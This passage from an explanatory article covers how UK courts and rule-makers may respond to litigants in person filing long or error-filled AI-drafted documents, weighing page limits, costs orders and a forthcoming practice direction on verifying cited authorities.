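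The great advantage of a length limit is that nobody has to find out whether the litigant used AI. If the builder's chatbot produces 30 pages alleging negligence, fraud and breach of his human rights, the judge can send them back without asking how he wrote them. The builder would then have to focus on his actual claim, that the cement was wet and cost him £4,000. He could still use a chatbot for this, since it can shorten a document as easily as lengthen one.

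A limit on length would not prevent errors. A two-page document can still cite an invented case, though the supplier's solicitor would find it sooner. A strict limit could also hurt someone with a complicated claim. A tenant describing three years of disrepair, for example, may not know which facts matter legally and would have to guess what to leave out. If the limit applied only to litigants in person, her landlord's solicitor could reply at any length. The Bar Council asked the CJC to think about this kind of different treatment. A limit for everyone, with permission to exceed it for a good reason, would be fairer.

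Others want litigants to pay for the trouble they cause. *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reported a call in September for judges to use the costs rules, and a comment by the former Lord Chancellor Robert Buckland that AI had changed the "economics of litigation". Drafting a claim once took hours, which discouraged people from bringing hopeless ones. The builder can now produce 30 pages in a few minutes, but the supplier still has to answer them.

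Costs orders can restore some of that discouragement, but they work badly in small cases. Most claims for up to £10,000 go to the small claims track, where the loser normally pays little of the other side's legal costs unless someone has behaved unreasonably. A judge might decide that filing 30 unchecked pages was unreasonable, but that would be hard to say of a litigant who did not know, and had not been told, that chatbots invent cases. This is another reason to produce the guidance before relying on penalties. Costs orders also have little effect on people who cannot pay them.

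### The next steps

Legal Futures, Carolino and Local Government Lawyer mention no deadline for the practice direction or the work on litigants in person. Rule changes would not normally take effect before April 2027, and the work on litigants in person is at an earlier stage because the CJC must first decide what approach to take. Carolino reports that the Rule Committee would then revise the practice direction as needed in light of the CJC's recommendations.

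The first version of the practice direction will probably be written for lawyers, which could cause confusion when only one side has one. A litigant in person might read that legal representatives must verify their authorities and reasonably conclude that the duty doesn't apply to people without a lawyer. The Rule Committee could prevent this by stating in the first version that everyone is responsible for what they file. The judiciary's guidance already tells judges to explain this to litigants.

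As Master of the Rolls, Birss would make the practice direction that his working group recommended. If he also succeeds Sir Geoffrey Vos as chair of the CJC, he will oversee the work on litigants in person, where his page limit is likely to be considered favourably.

Experts can learn what the courts expect before the new practice direction is drafted. They take instructions from solicitors and attend conferences, so advice like Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's can reach them quickly. Similar advice is unlikely to reach the builder, who may not learn that AI can invent cases until a judge questions one he has cited.
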